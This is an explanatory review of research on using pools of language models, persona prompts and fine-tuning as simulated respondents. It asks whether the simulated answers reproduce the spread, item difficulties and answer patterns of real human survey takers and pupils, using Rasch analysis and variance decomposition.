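# Pooling different language models to reproduce the spread of human answers

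## What must match when models stand in for people

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a test, survey or experiment in place of a person. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They draw each token at random according to a list of probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question differently. Researchers have had these models fill in questionnaires, sit school tests and play economic games, then compared the results with what people did. Many use one model and vary the person it imitates with a persona prompt, which is an instruction to answer as, say, a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio. Others collect answers from several different models, called a model pool, and count every run of every model as one respondent. They hope the pool's answers will spread out the way a human population's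 answers do.

Using models in place of people is appealing mostly because it costs less. Test developers need to know how hard a new question is before they can rely on it, and finding out normally means giving it to a sample of people. This pretesting is a real burden for adaptive tests and online courses because they need new questions all the time, as *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) points out. Survey researchers run pilots for similar reasons. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) lists the usual ones: to see whether a question draws varied answers, whether the planned subgroups will contain enough people, which wordings are ambiguous, and how large a sample the full survey needs. Experimenters also want a cheap way to try out their studies. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried 14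 models as stand-ins for the people who normally test whether an explanation of an AI system's decision is useful.

### Why a correct average is not enough

Some of these jobs require very little of a model. An experimenter may only want to know which of two explanations helps people more. Kenny and colleagues show that a model can get both averages wrong and still rank them correctly, as long as the difference between its two errors is smaller than the real gap. A model that rates everything half a point too high, for example, would still get the order right. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) lists what different jobs require. A pilot study needs the direction of an effect, but a sample-size calculation needs the effect's size and the variance (the average squared distance of answers from their mean), and a sample meant to replace people outright needs everything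 to match at once.

Simulated answers can match people's averages fairly well and still misjudge how much people differ, which matters when a decision depends on that spread. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They built one persona from each of 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 round of a Baltimore survey, had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new for 2026, and registered the predictions before the new round began. The simulated averages put the questions in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation). For the variances, the correlation was only 0.31, and the simulated variances were too small, averaging 0.06 against 0.10 for people. Sampling error cannot explain the low correlation, since the variances in two random halves of the human sample had a rank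 correlation of 0.92. The simulation would therefore have been a poor guide for a researcher trying to weed out questions that everybody answers alike.

Much of the literature nevertheless checks only the average. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which had some human evidence for comparison. All 14 checked the mean, and nine also checked the variance. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that 35 of 52 empirical papers checked only the average answer to each question.

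### Five things that can match or fail

When models and people take the same test, their answers can match in several ways, and a match in one guarantees little about the others. The two groups can match in their mean score, in how widely respondents' scores spread around that mean, in which questions are hard, in which wrong answers respondents choose, and in how each respondent's answers to different questions are related.

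When a model's answers vary too little, the missing answers usually belong to particular groups of people. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 personas on 14 questions about digital skills, such as sending files or scanning for malware. People chose the lowest of the four answers ("not at all") in 14 to 22 per cent of responses, while the model chose it in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Among people aged 60 and over with at most primary education, 86 per cent gave the lowest answer to every question about computers, but no persona in that group did. The model's average was also too high, but correcting it would still have left out these people, for whom a test developer needs to write easier questions.

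A set of answers can have the right distribution of scores but the wrong question difficulties. *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) showed this by taking real pupils' answers to a mathematics test, marked right or wrong, and shuffling each pupil's marks across the questions. Every pupil kept the same total, so the mean and spread of the scores did not change. But the marks no longer depended on the questions, and difficulties estimated from the shuffled data correlated with the real ones at 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

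Marking answers right or wrong also discards which wrong answer somebody chose. Good test writers choose the wrong options, or distractors, to catch particular misunderstandings. He-Yueya and colleagues print a question about what else must be a factor of a number that has 9 as a factor. A pupil who answers 18 has probably confused factors with multiples, while one who answers "impossible to say" has made some other mistake. A model pool could get this question wrong as often as pupils do, yet choose wrong answers that no pupil would. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' and students' wrong answers on 3,202 four-option questions, using open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models' probabilities for the distractors correlated with students' choices at 0.28 to 0.37. When a model erred, it picked the students' most common wrong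 answer about 50 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among three distractors. The models' mistakes therefore overlap with students' mistakes, but only partly.

How one respondent's answers relate to each other is the hardest of the five to see in a summary table. Two patients can have the same score on a depression questionnaire, one because of bad sleep and loss of interest, the other because of feelings of worthlessness and poor concentration. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real respondents who had the same total score, and found that the models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. In one comparison, the models' pattern of which symptoms occur together agreed with the human pattern at 0.13 to 0.61, while samples of real people reached 0.53 to 0.77. Adding random noise until the models varied as much as people reduced the models'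 agreement to between 0.01 and 0.12.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, reached a similar result on opinion surveys. They measured how far the hardest-to-match human respondents were from their nearest simulated neighbour, then divided by the same distance measured between people, so a fresh human sample would score about 1. On American answers to the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A sample that drew each answer independently from the human frequencies, without a model, scored 1.16, even though each simulated respondent's answers were unrelated to one another. Adjusting the models' answers to match the human distribution on every question brought their scores to between 1.13 and 1.15. A statistical generator that also copies how pairs of questions correlate scored 1.04.

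Width and coherence are connected because the variance of total scores is the sum of the variances of the single questions, plus a contribution from every pair of questions whose answers are correlated. For fifty questions that half the respondents each get right, the standard deviation of the total (the square root of its variance) is about 3.5 questions if the answers are unrelated. If every pair has a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 8.6. Most of the width of a score distribution can therefore come from respondents who are consistently good or consistently poor.

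### Where the spread comes from

The law of total variance divides any such spread into two parts. For people it reads

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid P)\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}(Y \mid P)\big)$$

where *Y* is an answer or a score, *P* is the person who gave it, and E stands for an average. The term E(Var(*Y* | *P*)) is variation within a person, the amount by which somebody's answers would change on taking the same test again. The term Var(E(*Y* | *P*)) is the difference between persons, the amount by which their own long-run averages differ. Both are large in practice. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that had put the same questions to the same people twice, about four weeks apart. Once they had subtracted the average answer to each question, 61.2 per cent of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise.

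For a model pool, the model *M* takes the place of the person:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M)\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}(Y \mid M)\big)$$

When models replace people, the first term is within-model variance, the variation among repeated runs of one model, and the second is between-model variance, the variation among the average answers of different models. The calculation is the same, but a thousand people give a thousand personal averages, whereas ten models with fifteen runs each fill 150 rows of the grid and give only ten averages.

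A toy example shows why the total alone is uninformative. Each of the two pools below contains two models, with two runs per model, and the figures are test scores out of 100.

| Pool | Model 1 | Model 2 | Within-model variance | Between-model variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40 | 60, 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Both pools have a mean of 50, a variance of 100 and the same histogram, so only a retest can tell them apart. In pool A, the model that scored 60 will score 60 again. In pool B, all the models are equally able and a score of 60 was luck, so a school test would have no differences in ability to measure.

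The same division applies to personas. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from the profile of one real respondent in the European Social Survey. The profile accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in the real respondents' answers. In the simulated answers, the variation due to the persona equalled 62 per cent of the human variance in one model and 47 per cent in another. Running a model again on the same persona added only 12 per cent of the variation that exists among people who share a profile. The simulated answers therefore differed too much between types of person and far too little within each type.

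Pooling different models may not fill that gap, because the variance between models depends on the instructions. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed the answers of 50 models to 1,310 questionnaire items. When the prompt told the models to answer as humans would, the typical variance of an item was about 61 per cent lower than under a neutral prompt. Asking for human answers made the models more alike, which is awkward for anyone pooling them to reproduce the spread of human answers.

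### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch model

To compare difficulties between groups of unequal skill, test researchers need a way to separate the question from the respondent. The simplest is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model. It places respondents and questions on a single scale and makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on the distance between them:

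$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the respondent's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is one half. A pupil with ability 0 has a chance of 1/(1 + *e*), or about 27 per cent, on a question of difficulty 1. A pupil with ability 2 has a 73 per cent chance on the same question. Nobody observes θ or *b* directly, so a computer estimates both from the grid of right and wrong answers, based on the fact that able respondents get more questions right and fewer respondents answer hard questions correctly.

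In the formula, lower ability reduces the chance of success on every question, but the order of the questions from easy to hard is the same for everybody. If models and pupils shared one set of difficulties, even a pool much cleverer than the pupils would therefore rank the questions correctly. He-Yueya and colleagues used this idea to define psychometric alignment, the correlation between the item difficulties estimated from model answers and those estimated from human answers. They checked the measure on artificial data, with two groups of 200 respondents and 50 questions. When one group was weaker and less varied but the difficulties were the same, alignment stayed at about 0.95. When the groups had equal ability but the difficulties of ten questions differed between them, it fell to 0.81, and when all fifty differed, it fell to 0.37. By design, the measure compares only difficulties and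 not the mean or width of the ability distributions. Because it uses only right and wrong marks, it also does not measure which distractors respondents chose.

### Sampling temperature

The cheapest way to make one model vary is to raise its sampling temperature. Before each token the model computes a score *z* for every candidate, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

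$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* divides the scores before they become probabilities. The higher *T* is, the more even the probabilities are. Suppose the model gives a question's three options scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Option A (score 2) | Option B (score 1) | Option C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

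As *T* approaches zero the model always picks A, and in practice a setting of 0 means just that. At very high temperatures each option approaches one third. The order of the options never changes, so if a model's favourite distractor is one that pupils avoid, no temperature will make it less popular than the distractor they prefer. (With a model that writes out its reasoning first, temperature acts on every token along the way and the effect on the final answer is less tidy.)

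Raising a model's temperature also differs from lowering a pupil's ability. If A is the right answer, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cuts the chance of success from 87 to 51 per cent, much as lower ability would, but if B is right, the same change raises the chance from 12 to 31 per cent. Under the Rasch model, lower ability never raises the chance of success. The effect of temperature in practice has to be tested, but in theory it mainly adds within-model variance, the kind found in pool B.

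### The hypothesis, and what pooling means

This leaves different models as the natural source of lasting differences between respondents. Pools of this kind rest on the hypothesis that models of different ability can stand in for people of different ability. In Rasch terms, this means that the models' abilities (θ) spread about as widely as people's and that the models share people's item difficulties (*b*). Combining small and large models easily produces a spread of abilities, but the difficulties will match only if a small model fails for something like the reasons a twelve-year-old fails. One reason for doubt is a finding cited by He-Yueya and colleagues that GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 29 than when it was 100, a difference that hardly exists in people.

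The idea is older than ChatGPT. In 2019, John Lalor's group trained many neural networks on different amounts of data, with some of the labels corrupted, and used their answers to estimate how hard a set of language tasks was.

The comparisons in this section require pooling, which means keeping each model run as a separate respondent. The result is a grid with one row per run, which has a spread of scores, a difficulty for each item and a pattern of answers within each row. Averaging combines the models' predictions into one number per item. It can be better for predicting a mean, because the errors of different models partly cancel, but it leaves no distribution to compare with the human one. Averaging the scores in pool A gives 50, which neither model ever scored. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees, using a composite score of similarity to the human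 data. The real answers of 100 of those employees scored 0.89, the best model 0.81 and the worst 0.59. The average of all the models scored 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging had removed variation between persons.

He-Yueya and colleagues put the pooling hypothesis to a direct test, with ten open-source models and fifty questions from school mathematics.

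## Ten open-source models take a school mathematics test

Two groups before He-Yueya's had treated a set of neural networks as a population of test-takers, both using language tests. In both cases, the questions that were hard for the networks only partly matched those that were hard for people.

### Artificial crowds before chatbots

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, wanted to measure how hard each example in a machine-learning dataset is. These datasets can hold hundreds of thousands of examples, far too many to give to people, so they had crowds of neural networks answer instead. One task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The other was to decide whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative. For each task they trained 1,000 copies of an LSTM, a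 kind of network that was common before today's language models. Each copy was trained on a random portion of the data, with some of the correct labels replaced by wrong ones. Copies with more data and fewer wrong labels did better, which gave the crowd a wide range of ability.

Lalor and colleagues then fitted the Rasch model to the crowd's marks, and to marks from 1,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The two sets of difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.41 on the sentence pairs and 0.33 on the film reviews. Two halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.99, so noise in the human data explains almost none of the shortfall. A more elaborate network with an external memory reached 0.50 and 0.39. They found this encouraging and expected that BERT, then a new model, would raise the correlations further.

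Artificial crowds did prove useful, though mostly for a different purpose. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024) uses them to estimate how difficult training examples are, so that a network can be trained on them in a sensible order. For that purpose, it matters much less whether people would find the same examples hard.

BERT is a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. In *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) tested the expectation about such models with 240 networks, 183 of them transformers, and 27 people. To make the networks differ, they varied the design, size, training text and amount of practice on the task. Some of these artificial individuals were untrained networks with random weights. The questions were again about pairs of sentences,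 this time sorted by the linguistic skill they require, with 15 questions for each of seven skills.

The results depended heavily on the skill. For questions about word meanings (a dog is an animal and is not a cat), the Rasch difficulties for the transformers correlated at 0.88 with those for people. The correlation was 0.61 for quantifiers such as "all" and "some", 0.52 for world knowledge, 0.16 for the more complicated kinds of logic, and 0.08 for negation inside a word. On that last skill, people got more than 90 per cent right and the models 55 per cent. Hardly anyone in the human group made mistakes, so there was little variation for the models to match.

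These numbers are less certain than they look, because with 15 questions, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.85. The seven skills were also the ones on which the models had improved most with training, which probably inflates the results. No group of models did better than random guessing at predicting whether people who do well overall also tend to get a particular question right. This measure matters a good deal for pooling, and test developers check it because a question without that property does not separate strong respondents from weak ones.

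A year later, the same group published the results again with a more favorable summary. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2022) concluded that transformers predict the human data "consistently well across most categories". The first paper had given equal weight to the categories in which the models did consistently poorly. The tables are the same in both papers, and the first summary seems fairer.

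### From two grids of marks to one correlation

Both groups were already correlating difficulties, and He-Yueya and colleagues turned the comparison into a fixed procedure called psychometric alignment. They fit the Rasch model separately to a grid of people's marks and to a grid of marks from the same number of model runs, then compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of difficulties.

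Each fit has its own zero point, normally the average ability of the group, so questions appear easier when the group is more able. This shift doesn't change a correlation, and neither does stretching the scale, as an example with four invented questions shows.

| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Alignment with pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
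| Much abler models | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
| Models that find question 2 harder than question 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Models with an order of their own | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The abler models get a perfect value, but a test developer could not use them to predict how many pupils will pass.

The artificial groups that He-Yueya and colleagues used to check the measure also provide a rough scale for interpreting real results. With 200 respondents in each group, changing the difficulty of five questions lowered alignment from about 0.95 to 0.87. Smaller groups give lower values because their difficulty estimates are noisier. With 150 respondents each, the size of the real experiment, alignment was 0.91 with no changed questions, 0.78 with ten and 0.29 with all fifty. Two groups that disagree about every question can therefore have a positive alignment,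 so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 is unimpressive.

In their other check, He-Yueya and colleagues shuffled each pupil's marks across the questions, which gave every question roughly the same pass rate, close to the pupils' overall average. The real difficulties ran from about −2 to 2. After the shuffle, the estimates fell within a band roughly one unit wide, and the remaining differences were due to chance.

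### Fifty questions and 150 rows

The pupils in the experiment used Eedi, an online mathematics platform, between September 2018 and May 2020. He-Yueya and colleagues extracted the text from a public dataset of questions stored as pictures, leaving out those with graphs or diagrams. They released the resulting set of 443,433 answers from 2,287 pupils, mostly aged 11 or 12, to 573 multiple-choice questions. From this set they drew 50 questions and 150 pupils who had answered all of them. They chose 150 pupils because the questions' difficulties were not stable with fewer.

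Mathematics was a good choice because the Rasch model requires respondents who fail, and language models at the time still differed widely in mathematical ability, whereas most could handle simple vocabulary. All ten models were open-source, which here means that anyone could download and run them.

| Family | Base models | Further trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | |
| Llemma, specialised in mathematics | llemma_7b, llemma_34b | |
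| DeepSeekMath | deepseek-math-7b-base | deepseek-math-7b-instruct, deepseek-math-7b-rl |
| Llama 3 | Meta-Llama-3-8B, Meta-Llama-3-70B | Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct |

The number before "b" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Base models have learned only to continue text, so the researchers showed them three example questions with answers before the real one. The other four models had further training in following instructions or solving problems. The researchers gave them the question without examples and asked them to reason step by step and finish with one of the four letters.

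Each model answered the fifty questions 15 times, at sampling temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. The ten models together produced 150 rows of answers to compare with those of the 150 pupils.

For an upper limit, He-Yueya and colleagues drew 20 other samples of 150 pupils and compared each with the original 150. Alignment averaged 0.93. For a lower limit, they simulated respondents who guessed, with a one in four chance of answering each question correctly, and got 0.05. They show the pool's result as a bar in a chart, without giving the number. They describe it as falling short of strong alignment and report that prompts describing individual pupils did better. The best of those prompts reached 0.58, which would put the pool below that.

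### What failed

The pool's alignment was low because some questions that the pupils found easy were relatively hard for the pool, and the other way round. Neither greater skill nor a narrower spread of abilities would explain the result by itself, since the artificial groups kept a high alignment when they differed only in ability.

Extreme ability can still lower alignment indirectly. If nearly every run gets a question right, there are too few mistakes to estimate its difficulty well, and the estimate becomes mostly noise. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* makes this point about simulated pupils with too little spread, and adds that easy questions suffer most. The artificial groups in He-Yueya and colleagues' checks were never able enough to reach this point. Some of the pool's shortfall may therefore be noise from questions that almost no model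 missed, though a pool with several small base models should have made plenty of errors.

The chart does not show whether the pool's scores were spread as widely as the pupils', or whether the models picked the same distractors. A pool could have failed this test and still produced a plausible histogram. That combination is the main concern because most people would check the histogram first.

### How fair a test of pooling was it?

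The experiment is a limited test of diversity because its ten models come from only four families, and seven of them are either Llama 3 or DeepSeekMath. Models within a family are closely related. For example, the DeepSeekMath "instruct" model is the base model with further training, and the "rl" model is the instruct model with further training. Such models probably share many blind spots. A pool of ten unrelated models might have done better, although few unrelated open models were available in 2024.

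The runs are not very independent either. He-Yueya and colleagues do not say how they divided the 15 runs per model among the three temperatures. If they divided them evenly, 50 of the 150 rows come from temperature 0, where a model normally repeats itself, and those rows would contain only about ten different sets of answers. Whatever the split, 150 runs of ten models provide far less information than 150 independent respondents, so comparing them with 150 different children is somewhat harsh.

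The prompts for all six base models included worked examples, while those for the four further trained models did not. If the two kinds of model did poorly on different questions, this design cannot show whether the training or the prompt was the cause. It would have been easy to run the four further trained models with both kinds of prompt.

He-Yueya and colleagues told the models to give the right answer, not to answer like children, so the experiment relied on the models' natural weaknesses resembling those of an 11-year-old. This is a worthwhile test of pooling on its own, but it leaves open whether a pool would do better if every model were told to answer as a pupil. The researchers tried many models without personas, and personas with one model at a time, but did not combine the two.

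The chart also has no bar for a single model with the ordinary prompt, so it does not show whether pooling raised alignment a good deal over the typical member of the pool or had no effect. The result establishes only that these ten models together were not enough. The test also covered only mathematics questions without diagrams, answered by pupils in England who had chosen to use one platform.

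### One model playing 150 children

The persona experiments used one model instead of a pool. He-Yueya and colleagues described each real pupil in the test set by age, sex and whether the pupil qualified for free school meals, and told the model to pretend to be that pupil. They also gave the model earlier questions and responses from the same pupil. The ten-model pool never had this extra information, so any advantage over the pool may come partly from it.

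They tried three versions of the instruction. The simplest asked the model to solve the problem as that pupil. The second asked it to explain first whether it thought it could solve the problem. The third added that it should reason normally if the pupil could solve the problem, and otherwise respond plausibly as somebody struggling. The third version generally worked best on the mathematics questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.58 with it, compared with 0.50 with the simplest version.

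They repeated the exercise on two vocabulary datasets. In WordBank, parents report which words on a list their child, aged 16 to 30 months, can say. The Duolingo data record whether English speakers learning Spanish on the app got a word right.

| Test | Another sample of real people | Best persona result | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi mathematics | 0.93 | 0.58 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.05 |
| WordBank | 0.97 | 0.61 (Llama 3 70B) | −0.09 |
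| Duolingo | 0.74 | 0.43 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.07 |

These results are for a temperature of 0.7. All three are well above chance but far from the human figure. The Duolingo ceiling is lower because learners got over 87 per cent of the words right, which leaves less information about the hard ones. Adding more characteristics to the personas did not help. This is perhaps not surprising, since knowing that a child is 11, female and poor barely helps predict whether she confuses factors with multiples.

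Temperature made no consistent difference. Raising it to 1 changed the best mathematics result from 0.58 to 0.54 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.44 to 0.51 for Llama 3 70B. This fits the idea that temperature mostly adds noise to a model's answers and has little effect on which questions it tends to get wrong.

The paper's most quoted finding is that smaller models match people better than larger ones, but the evidence is mixed. On the mathematics questions, the best 8B correlation was 0.58, against 0.44 for the 70B model and 0.20 for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study. Training that makes a model more capable may also remove the mistakes that made it resemble a child. On WordBank, however, the larger Llama did clearly better, at 0.61 against 0.40, and on mathematics at temperature 1 the gap between the two Llamas shrinks to 0.54 against 0.51. Each correlation also rests on fifty questions,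 which gives a value of 0.58 a 95 per cent interval from about 0.36 to 0.74. The standard deviations in the paper are much smaller, mostly 0.02 to 0.04 on mathematics, but they do not include the variation that would come from drawing a different set of fifty questions.

Later work supports a weaker claim. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to judge how hard questions are, which is a different task from answering them, and found that larger models were not reliably better at it. The models also agreed with each other more than with people. This is a problem for pooling, because adding more models does not cancel errors that they all share.

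Very able models can also give answers that vary too little. On WordBank, GPT-3.5's answers to the simplest persona prompt varied so little that He-Yueya and colleagues could not fit the Rasch model. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees* cites *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) for the finding that strong general-purpose models reached the 95th to 99th percentile of American pupils on some national mathematics and reading tests. A pool of only current leading models, answering as well as they can, would therefore probably make too few mistakes on Eedi's questions to give usable difficulty estimates.

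Personas have improved since then, mainly by describing what a pupil can do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees* broke a 15-question test on subtracting fractions into five skills, such as simplifying a fraction or borrowing from a whole number. Each simulated pupil got a list of the skills it had mastered and those it lacked, chosen at random with even odds for each skill. For the best of eight model configurations, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning mode on, the rank correlation with human difficulties rose from 0.24 without the list to 0.86 with it. The correlation reached 0.90 when each combination of skills was as common as among real pupils.

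That is a large improvement on the 0.58 from a single model, but it is the best configuration's result on a short test of one narrow topic, where experts had already identified the skills each question needs. Eedi's questions cover a much wider range of topics. A later role-play study, *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), got a correlation of only 0.31 on 150 of them.

### Training on pupils' answers

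He-Yueya and colleagues also tried using examples, rather than instructions, to make models fail like children. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeekMath 7B, continuing the models' training on real people's responses. Each training example contained a description of a pupil and some of that pupil's earlier answers, including the wrong ones. None of the fifty test questions and none of the test pupils appeared in the training data, so a good result would have meant that the model had learned something general about how pupils make mistakes.

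Fine-tuning did better than the best persona prompt on WordBank, even with data from only a few children, but not on mathematics or Duolingo. He-Yueya and colleagues suggest that this is because the training words in WordBank were more similar to the test words. That seems plausible, since it is easier to predict whether toddlers say "cat" from data showing that they say "dog" and "ball" but not "because" than to predict a pupil's answer to a question on factors from their wrong answer to one on angles.

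The models were trained on many mistakes made by children, but they still predicted the difficulty of new mathematics questions no better than a model with a good prompt. This is evidence against the idea that they lack only exposure to such mistakes. Larger models or other training methods might still succeed.

### How many real pupils would do as well?

For WordBank, He-Yueya and colleagues' best fine-tuned model reached an alignment of 0.58 on the test words, about as good as data from 10 to 20 real children. This was the most successful of the three fine-tuning experiments, yet a researcher could have matched it by collecting data from a small group of children.

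For the mathematics test a rough estimate is possible from the human ceiling. Suppose that difficulties estimated from *n* pupils contain random error, and that the error variance is *c*/*n* times the variance of the true difficulties. The expected correlation between estimates from *n* pupils and estimates from *m* other pupils is then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + c/n)(1 + c/m)}}$$

Two samples of 150 pupils correlated at 0.93, so *c* is about 11. With *m* = 150, the formula gives the alignment expected from a smaller number of real pupils.

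| Real pupils | Expected alignment |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 150 | 0.93 |

By this estimate, the best persona prompt was about as useful as answers from six pupils. The calculation is crude and probably overstates slightly how well very small groups do, since the Rasch model cannot give a sensible difficulty to a question that all six pupils get right. It also shows how much the small number of models could matter. If the 15 runs of each model mostly repeated one another, a pool of ten models would fall well short of 0.93 even if each model represented pupils as well as a real child does.

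Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, reached a similar answer with a different method, using He-Yueya and colleagues' Eedi data and newer models. They used 412 of the questions and gave each model profiles with a pupil's sex, age and socioeconomic status. Their measure is based on each question's pass rate rather than the ranking of difficulties. It starts from the confidence interval a researcher would put around the simulated pass rate. With few simulated answers, the interval is wide and usually contains the true pass rate. As answers accumulate, it narrows around the model's pass rate, and if that is wrong, the interval eventually excludes the true rate. In their illustration, where the true rate is 40 per cent and the model's is 60, this takes about 18 simulated answers.

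Huang and colleagues looked for the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contained the real pass rate on nearly all the questions. They halved that number because they had deliberately widened the intervals. The result can be read as the number of real people the model is worth. On a set of American opinion questions, the best model, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. On the Eedi questions, all eight models, including GPT-5 mini, were worth around 20 pupils or fewer.

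They tested the models one at a time, so their result does not show how well pools work. But it suggests that the poor match on Eedi was not due only to the weakness of the small open models of 2024. It also gives a reason to distrust large simulated samples, since a thousand more answers from the same model narrow the interval without correcting the model's mistakes.

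## Two model pools that came closer to real students

A group at Berkeley got a much better result from six models in the same year that the ten-model pool did badly on Eedi's questions. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024) gave the models a college algebra test. The difficulties estimated from the models' answers ranked the questions nearly as well as those estimated from 50 people's answers. Two years later, *Take Out Your Calculators* combined the answers of several models to predict which mathematics questions American pupils find hard, with a correlation of up to 0.82. Both pools predicted difficulty well but were much weaker at reproducing a student population.

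### Six models and twenty algebra questions

The test had 20 questions from a free online textbook's lesson on linear equations in one variable. A typical question asks for the slope of the line through two given points. At least 99 American undergraduates, recruited on the paid-survey site Prolific, had answered each question in an earlier study.

The six models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, Google's Gemini-Pro and Cohere's Command R Plus. Liu and colleagues ran each one 150 times, with all 20 questions in a single prompt and no persona, and one team member marked the answers by hand. They fitted the Rasch model to the students' marks, held the question difficulties fixed, and used them to place every run on the students' ability scale. They also estimated a separate set of difficulties from each language model's answers.

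| Respondents | Mean ability | Standard deviation | Rank correlation of difficulties with students' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Command R Plus | −0.40 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Gemini-Pro | −0.54 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 | −1.81 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Students | 0.00 | 0.98 | |

Five of the six models were within about half a unit of the average student, so the pool was at roughly the right level. But each model's runs were much more alike than the students were.

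Even the small spread within each model may be mostly luck. A respondent whose ability never changed would still score differently on each attempt, and on a 20-question test this alone can spread the ability estimates by about 0.45. The students' spread of 0.98 also includes some luck, but it is too large to be mostly luck.

### One weak model supplies most of the width

Liu and colleagues concluded that no single model could represent the students but that a mixture could come closer. Their figures are enough to check this with the law of total variance. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of runs from all six models. Its mean ability is −0.35. The within-model variance is the average of the six squared standard deviations, or 0.18. The between-model variance is the average squared distance of the six means from −0.35, or 0.53. The standard deviation of the whole pool is then

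$$\sqrt{0.18 + 0.53} \approx 0.84$$

The pool has about three quarters of the students' variance, while GPT-3.5, the most varied single model, has about a third, so on this measure pooling comes closer to the students' spread than any single model does.

But most of the gain comes from Llama 2. Without it, the between-model variance falls from 0.53 to 0.13 and the standard deviation falls to 0.55, slightly lower than for GPT-3.5 alone. Removing any one of the other five models leaves a standard deviation between 0.82 and 0.91.

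It matters that the width came from Llama 2 alone because, at least on this test, Llama 2 did not resemble a weak student. How hard a question was for Llama 2 had no relation to how hard it was for students. The ability scale can't show this, because when everyone answers the same questions, a Rasch ability estimate depends only on how many answers are right, not which ones. A student who gets the easy half of the test right and a model that gets a random half right receive the same ability estimate.

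The pool also has few strong respondents. If each model's abilities followed a bell curve, about 4 per cent of the pool would be above 1 on the scale, compared with about 15 per cent of a bell-shaped group with the students' mean and spread. The second figure is only a guide, because the students' real distribution had two peaks. Adding a weak model widens the pool downwards, and widening it upwards would take a model much better at algebra than any of these six.

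### Did the mixture rank the questions better?

Liu and colleagues took 50 of the students, found the model run most similar to each, and counted how often each model appeared among the matches. They then drew new runs at random in those proportions, rather than in equal shares.

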